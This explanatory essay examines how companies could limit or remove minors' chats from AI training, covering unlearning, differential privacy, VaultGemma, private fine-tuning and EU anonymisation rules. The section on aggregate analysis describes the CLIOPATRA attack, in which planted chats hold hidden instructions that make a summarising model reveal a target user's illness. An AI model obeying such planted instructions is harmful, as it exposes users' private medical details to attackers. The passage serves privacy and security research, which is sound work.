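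The ideal result is a model that behaves as if the company had never used the chat. Making the girl's sentences extremely improbable doesn't achieve this, because a strangely low probability for an ordinary sentence about ratios may reveal that somebody worked to remove it.

Recent tests suggest that many unlearning methods hide information instead of removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took models that had supposedly forgotten news articles and books and rounded the models' weights to lower precision, a routine way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the material before rounding and 83% after. These methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding can undo the changes.

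Further training can also bring back material that a model was trained to forget. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues trained such models on loosely related public text, and general information about Harry Potter was enough to make a model reproduce passages of the books again. By the same logic, a company that fine-tuned its model on ordinary school conversations might revive a chat it thought it had removed.

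Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report a more promising approach in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They partly scrambled the weights of a copy of an unlearned model, then trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers. The copy resisted attempts to recover the removed material about as well as a model retrained without it, using 60–80% as much computing. However, they removed whole abilities and subjects, not one person's conversations. The method also takes so much computing that a company would use it only for thousands of families at once.

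Leaving data out from the start still works better than removing it later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. Their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the subject, over ten times more than models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

None of these experiments involved minors' chats. A chat that appeared once among trillions of words may have left too little trace to recover, while a name repeated in forty chats is closer to the cases tested. Attackers need access to the model's weights to round them, and at least a fine-tuning service to retrain the model. Unlearning therefore protects data better in a model that stays on the company's servers than in one the public can download.

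### What a company can promise a parent

Suppose a mother consented in January to training on her son's chats and withdraws her consent in June. The company can truthfully promise to delete the chats by a stated date, including reviewers' copies, and to leave them out of any training that starts after her request. It can also promise to rebuild its small classifiers without them. If it has already separated some chats from his account, it has to tell her it can't find those.

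If the company wants to try unlearning, it has to do so before deleting the chats, because the method needs the text. It should then test whether the model still completes the boy's sentences, and tell his mother the result. It may be able to say truthfully that it tested the model and could not get it to repeat her son's words, but without retraining, nobody can currently support the claim that the model has forgotten him.

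For the chatbot itself, the most useful promise a company can make is probably a date for retiring the model. Companies replace their models often, and unless they are ordered to delete a large model, replacing it is usually how they will stop using what it learned from a child's chats. But a new model may start from the old one's weights or train on its answers, which could pass on some of the chats' influence. The company should promise to train the new model without either, or say plainly that it will not do so. Neither a retirement date nor this second promise can cover copies of the model that the public has already downloaded.

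## Differential privacy and other ways to learn without exposing a child

A company can limit one child's influence on a large model during training, but nobody can reliably remove that influence afterward. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data, or a single record, can change what training produces.

### What the guarantee means

Imagine that a company trains a model twice, once with Ana's only chat and once without it. Private training adds random noise, so each run could produce any of a huge number of slightly different models. Differential privacy requires every outcome to be almost as likely in one run as in the other. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. If *D* and *D′* are datasets that differ only in Ana's chat, *A* is the training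 process and *S* is any set of possible models, then

Pr[*A*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*A*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ,

and the same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped.

Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which the two probabilities may differ to exp(ε), or about 2.718 raised to the power ε. An epsilon of 0.5 allows a factor of 1.65, and an epsilon of 2 allows 7.4. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, roughly the chance that this limit fails to hold. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule that delta should be well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

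Suppose a classmate thinks there is a 1% chance that a company trained its self-harm classifier on one of Ana's chats. If epsilon is 2, and leaving delta aside, no test of the classifier can justify raising his estimate above about 7%. If he starts at 50%, the limit is 88%, so he could still learn a good deal in the worst case. An epsilon of 0.5 would lower that limit to 62%. Unlike filters that remove names, differential privacy guarantees these limits whatever else he knows about Ana, even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

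### How private training works

Ordinary training moves the weights using one gradient for a whole batch of examples. The standard private method, called DP-SGD, changes this in four ways:

1. The company calculates a separate gradient *g* for each chat in the batch.
2. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit *C*. The clipped gradient is *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖/*C*), where ‖*g*‖ is the gradient's length. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size.
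3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ*C*, divides by the number of chats in the batch, and updates the weights with the result.
4. It adds the privacy cost of that step to a running total.

Clipping limits how much any one chat can change the model's weights, so the company knows how much noise will hide that change. Without the limit, a very unusual chat could change the weights so much that the noise wouldn't hide it.

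Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so the running total matters. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) introduced a more precise way to calculate that total. In one of its examples, each step uses 1% of the data, σ is 4 and training makes 400 passes through the full dataset. For the same training, an older formula gives an epsilon of 24.22 and the new one gives 2.55. Epsilon is therefore a proven upper limit on leakage, and the real leakage may be lower.

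### Protecting a chat or protecting a child

A company has to choose what a differential privacy guarantee protects, which researchers call the privacy unit. If the unit is a single chat, a child with one chat is well protected, but a child with forty is less protected because those chats together can affect the model far more.

| What the company protects | Epsilon for Ana (one chat) | Epsilon for Bea (forty chats) | Factor for Bea |
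|---|---|---|---|
| Each chat, at epsilon 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | About 485 million |
| Each child, at epsilon 2 | 2 | 2 | About 7.4 |

A factor of 485 million is no protection in practice. The guarantee no longer rules out the model revealing Bea's chats, though that doesn't mean it will. Under the general conversion rule, delta also grows by a factor of (exp(*k*ε) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1) for *k* chats. For Bea that is about 748 million, which would turn a delta of one in 10 billion into a 7.5% chance of failure.

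*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) derives a tighter conversion for DP-SGD. With delta held fixed, epsilon grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples per user, instead of exponentially. This avoids the worst of the problem with delta, but forty chats from one user still weaken the guarantee a great deal.

There are two main ways to protect all of a user's chats together. The company can cap the number of chats it takes from each child and add enough noise to cover that many. Or it can sample children at random instead of chats, average each child's gradients, and clip each average. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) found that the median number of examples per user was a good cap for the first method. If the median teenager had five chats, the company would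 discard 35 of Bea's 40 chats.

Protecting each user doesn't protect everyone the chats are about. If thirty pupils tell a chatbot the same rumour about a classmate, an epsilon of 2 protects each pupil who typed it, but the epsilon for all thirty together is 60, so the model may still learn the rumour. The classmate may never have used the chatbot. If the guarantee is per account, a child with two accounts likewise has double the advertised epsilon. Parents therefore need to know what unit the guarantee protects, as well as epsilon and delta.

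### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start. It was then the largest openly available model trained this way, though it is far smaller than the models behind leading chatbots. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), epsilon is at most 2 and delta at most about one in 9 billion. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

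The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size without the guarantee, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 52% | 71% | 51% |
| Choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) | 39% | 61% | 48% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11% | 40% | 6% |

Differential privacy probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two Google models, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design. In a blog post, Sinha and McKenna (2025) wrote that VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from about five years earlier.

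Training with differential privacy also takes more computing power. Each training step averaged the gradients of about 518,000 sequences, so that the noise was small compared with what the gradients had in common. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing in this kind of training. Based on that work, Sinha and McKenna advise training a much smaller model than usual, with much larger batches.

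Google gave VaultGemma the openings of about a million passages from its training data and found none that the model could complete from memory. But in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested it on passages that appear at least five times in a large public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for the comparable Gemma 2 model. Google's guarantee still holds, because it treats every copy of a passage as a separate unit, but for that reason it would be a poor choice for Bea, who introduces herself the same way forty times. Sinha and McKenna themselves recommend protecting whole users where a company knows which data belongs to whom, as it usually does with chats.

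### Private fine-tuning

A company that keeps minors' chats out of pretraining needs private training only for fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than private pretraining. The technical report on VaultGemma warns that private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected. It therefore wouldn't help a child whose school newsletter was in that data.

Ganesh and Charles fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on news articles and posts from a programming forum, protecting all of each user's text. The fine-tuned model performed better than the original, so it learned something useful despite the noise.

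Protecting whole users makes a model worse, and how much worse depends heavily on the text. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. With up to ten emails from each Enron sender, perplexity was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at an epsilon of 8 and 35.2 at an epsilon of 1. With book summaries, where the protected unit was a book, it rose only from 25.6 to 27.3. Minors' chats are probably closer to the emails, since people write both in their own style about their own lives.

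In 2026, researchers were still trying to narrow the performance gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning. *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) describes the gap as substantial and reports that fine-tuning a model selectively gives better results than earlier private methods with the same privacy guarantee. The tools are also easier to get. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presents the free software library that Google used for VaultGemma as a way for other organisations to fine-tune models on their own data.

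Differential privacy can also make a model's answers less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write new ones. On AI topics that were new to the model, automated checks found 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. The figure was 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so the stricter setting produced no measurable gain in accuracy. The model made up facts instead of leaving out those it had failed to learn.

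This failure to learn rare facts is what the company wants when the fact is a child's secret, but it is dangerous when the fact is a local helpline number, because the model may give a frightened child a wrong one. Ramesh and colleagues found no sign that private fine-tuning damaged what the model already knew from ordinary pretraining. A company should therefore teach a chatbot such numbers from public sources, without added noise, and use minors' chats only to learn how minors ask for help.

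### Small groups lose the most

Much of the case for training on minors' chats is that models trained on adults' chats misunderstand minors. Training with differential privacy can undo part of the benefit of including minors' chats. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that it lowers accuracy most for groups with few examples. Their privately trained model for recognising gender in photographs was much less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider than in the ordinary version.

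Clipping and noise both make it harder for a model to learn from a small group. A model makes larger errors on unfamiliar examples, so their gradients are longer and clipping shrinks them more. The noise is the same size for everyone, but a small group has fewer gradients to outweigh it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch holds 980 adults' chats and 20 teenagers', the clipping limit is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The adults' gradients can push the weights in one direction with a combined strength of up to 980, while the teenagers' can push in another with a strength of at most 20. Noise of 10 is about 1% of the adults' maximum and half of the teenagers'. Training for longer would average out some of the noise, but it would also raise epsilon.

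Later researchers accepted that the effect exists and tried to correct it. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) examines ways to prevent the unequal loss. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) describes a measure that Esipova and colleagues use, the ordinary model's accuracy on a group minus the private model's average accuracy. A company could calculate this for 13-year-olds and for adults and publish the difference. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, still lists amplified bias among the weaknesses of DP-SGD.

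The company could train a separate model on minors' chats alone, so that minors are no longer a minority in the data. That would help the model learn slang that thousands of teenagers share. It wouldn't help much with the few who hint at abuse in an unusual way, because they would be a small group in that dataset too. Differential privacy hides what is peculiar to a few children, and that includes some of the most serious dangers. Experts' invented examples can fill part of this gap, and they don't need added noise because they don't describe real people.

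### Other methods and what they protect against

Differential privacy limits what someone can learn from a finished model. Other methods deal with different threats, and a company can combine them.

| Method | Someone questioning the model | Staff reading chats | A leak of stored chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training on real chats | Protects, within the limits of epsilon and the unit | Doesn't protect | Doesn't protect |
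| Private synthetic chats | Protects in the same way | Staff can read the synthetic chats instead | Protects only if the company deletes the originals |
| Federated learning | Protects only with differential privacy added | Protects if chats stay on the device | Protects if chats stay on the device |
| Aggregate analysis | No model trains on the chats, but summaries can leak | Mostly protects | Doesn't protect |
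| A separate model, never released | Keeps outsiders away from the model | Doesn't protect | Doesn't protect |

**Private synthetic chats** are artificial conversations written by a small model that the company has fine-tuned on real chats with differential privacy. The company then trains its chatbot on them. The privacy guarantee still holds whatever the company does with the artificial chats, as long as it doesn't go back to the real ones. Engineers can read, label and correct the artificial chats without reading any child's words.

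Private models tend to make up facts, but that matters less here because an artificial child's story doesn't have to be true. The company should have experts or a better model write the answers, which do have to be true. But the small model will seldom reproduce rare kinds of danger, because private models struggle to learn them.

**Federated learning** keeps the data on each user's device. The phone calculates how the model should change and sends the company only that update. An update can still reveal something about the messages used to calculate it, so companies often add user-level differential privacy. Charles and colleagues note that earlier experiments of this kind trained small models because phones have limited memory and bandwidth.

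This could suit a talking toy or a keyboard that works without the internet. It does little for a typical chatbot, which runs on the company's servers and has to receive a child's message before it can answer.

**Aggregate analysis** lets staff study what users talk about without opening their chats. Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, has a language model answer a set question about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for. The system groups similar answers, drops groups with too few conversations or users, and has a model describe the rest. A company could use a similar system to discover that its chatbot often gives teenagers poor advice about panic attacks, then write better training examples.

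Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that in 2026 three outside research groups used the system to study samples of roughly 250,000 conversations each, seeing only the grouped results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed.

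The system has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, however, and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on it. The researchers ran their own copy of the system on artificial medical chats mixed with real public ones. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted chats that mentioned these details. The system grouped the planted chats with the target's chat, and hidden instructions in them made the summarising model reveal the target's illness. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer.

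Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult on the live system, because an attacker wouldn't know the study's dates in advance and the planted chats would have to get through random sampling and human review. That seems right for most attackers, but Anthropic assumes that an attacker knows only what the public could find out, and a classmate or parent may already know a child's symptoms. Annamalai and colleagues mention a similar system, Urania, that does have a formal guarantee. Urania would be a better example to follow for analysing minors' chats.

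Aggregate analysis also misses rare problems because it deliberately drops small groups. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group size substantially, which would improve privacy but make a danger that affects nine children even less likely to appear.

**A separate model that the company never releases**, such as a self-harm classifier, can't be queried directly by strangers. That protection ends if the company loses control of the model, for example through theft or a bankruptcy sale. For a classifier trained on a few thousand sensitive chats, combining secrecy with differential privacy is safer than using either alone, provided the classifier still works well enough with the added noise.

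### What a company still has to decide

Consent is a separate question. If Bea says no and the company trains on her chats with differential privacy, it has still used them against her wishes. The method does weaken the objection that training is irreversible. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) describes the guarantee as approximating the effect of individual opt-outs, because the model is nearly the same as if one person had stayed out. A company that protects each user at an epsilon of 2 can therefore give a mother who withdraws her consent much stronger assurance than a company that trains without differential privacy. That assurance doesn't extend to large numbers of families. If 1,000 withdrew together, the epsilon for their combined influence would be 2,000, which is too high to limit it.

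Differential privacy can make a company keep chats linked to accounts for longer. To protect all of a child's chats together, the company has to know which ones came from that child, so it can't fully separate them from accounts until it has prepared the training data. The noise that differential privacy adds doesn't protect the raw chats, so the company still needs to delete them on time.

Differential privacy is meant to allow learning about children as a group, so even a very small epsilon can't stop a company from using what it learns about 13-year-olds on another 13-year-old. Anthropic similarly doesn't count conclusions about large groups of anonymous users as a privacy harm, which is reasonable for research.

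### Whether regulators accept it as anonymisation

A company would gain a lot if regulators treated a privately trained model as anonymous, because the GDPR would then no longer apply to running it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) come closest to settling whether such a model is anonymous. The board invited comments on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

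Under the draft, data counts as anonymous if it contains no unique combination of details about one person and nobody can link it to other records about that person or infer anything specific and meaningful about them from it. Data that fails any of these three tests needs further analysis.

For the third test, the EDPB suggests a comparison much like differential privacy. An assessor can produce the data once with a person's records and once without them. If both versions support the same conclusion about her, that conclusion comes from knowledge about people in general and doesn't count against the company. The board applies the test to AI models and synthetic data as well as to tables.

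The draft doesn't make differential privacy a safe harbour, though. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, points out that it doesn't specify when companies should use the technique. The legal test, which sets no value of epsilon, is whether the chance of identifying someone is insignificant in reality, given the means that people are reasonably likely to use. Those people can include a child's friends and neighbours.

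Anonymisation must also work for everyone in a dataset. If it doesn't, the company has to treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the parts separately. That counts against protecting single chats, because a guarantee that covers Ana but not Bea would probably fail. A small epsilon for each user, backed by failed attempts to extract data from the finished model, would be strong evidence of anonymity. Limits on who can use a model help, but the board thinks they aren't enough alone.

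A company may still have broken the law in making a model that passes. The EDPB treats anonymisation as a use of personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for it, and one of the law's exceptions if the chats include sensitive data. If the anonymisation is part of the same activity as the earlier use of the chats and serves the same purposes, the board presumes that the basis and exception for that use also cover it. The original chats remain personal data as long as the company can identify the people in them. Adam's Law in California probably works similarly, since it restricts how companies use minors' identifiable chats, and private training is still a use.
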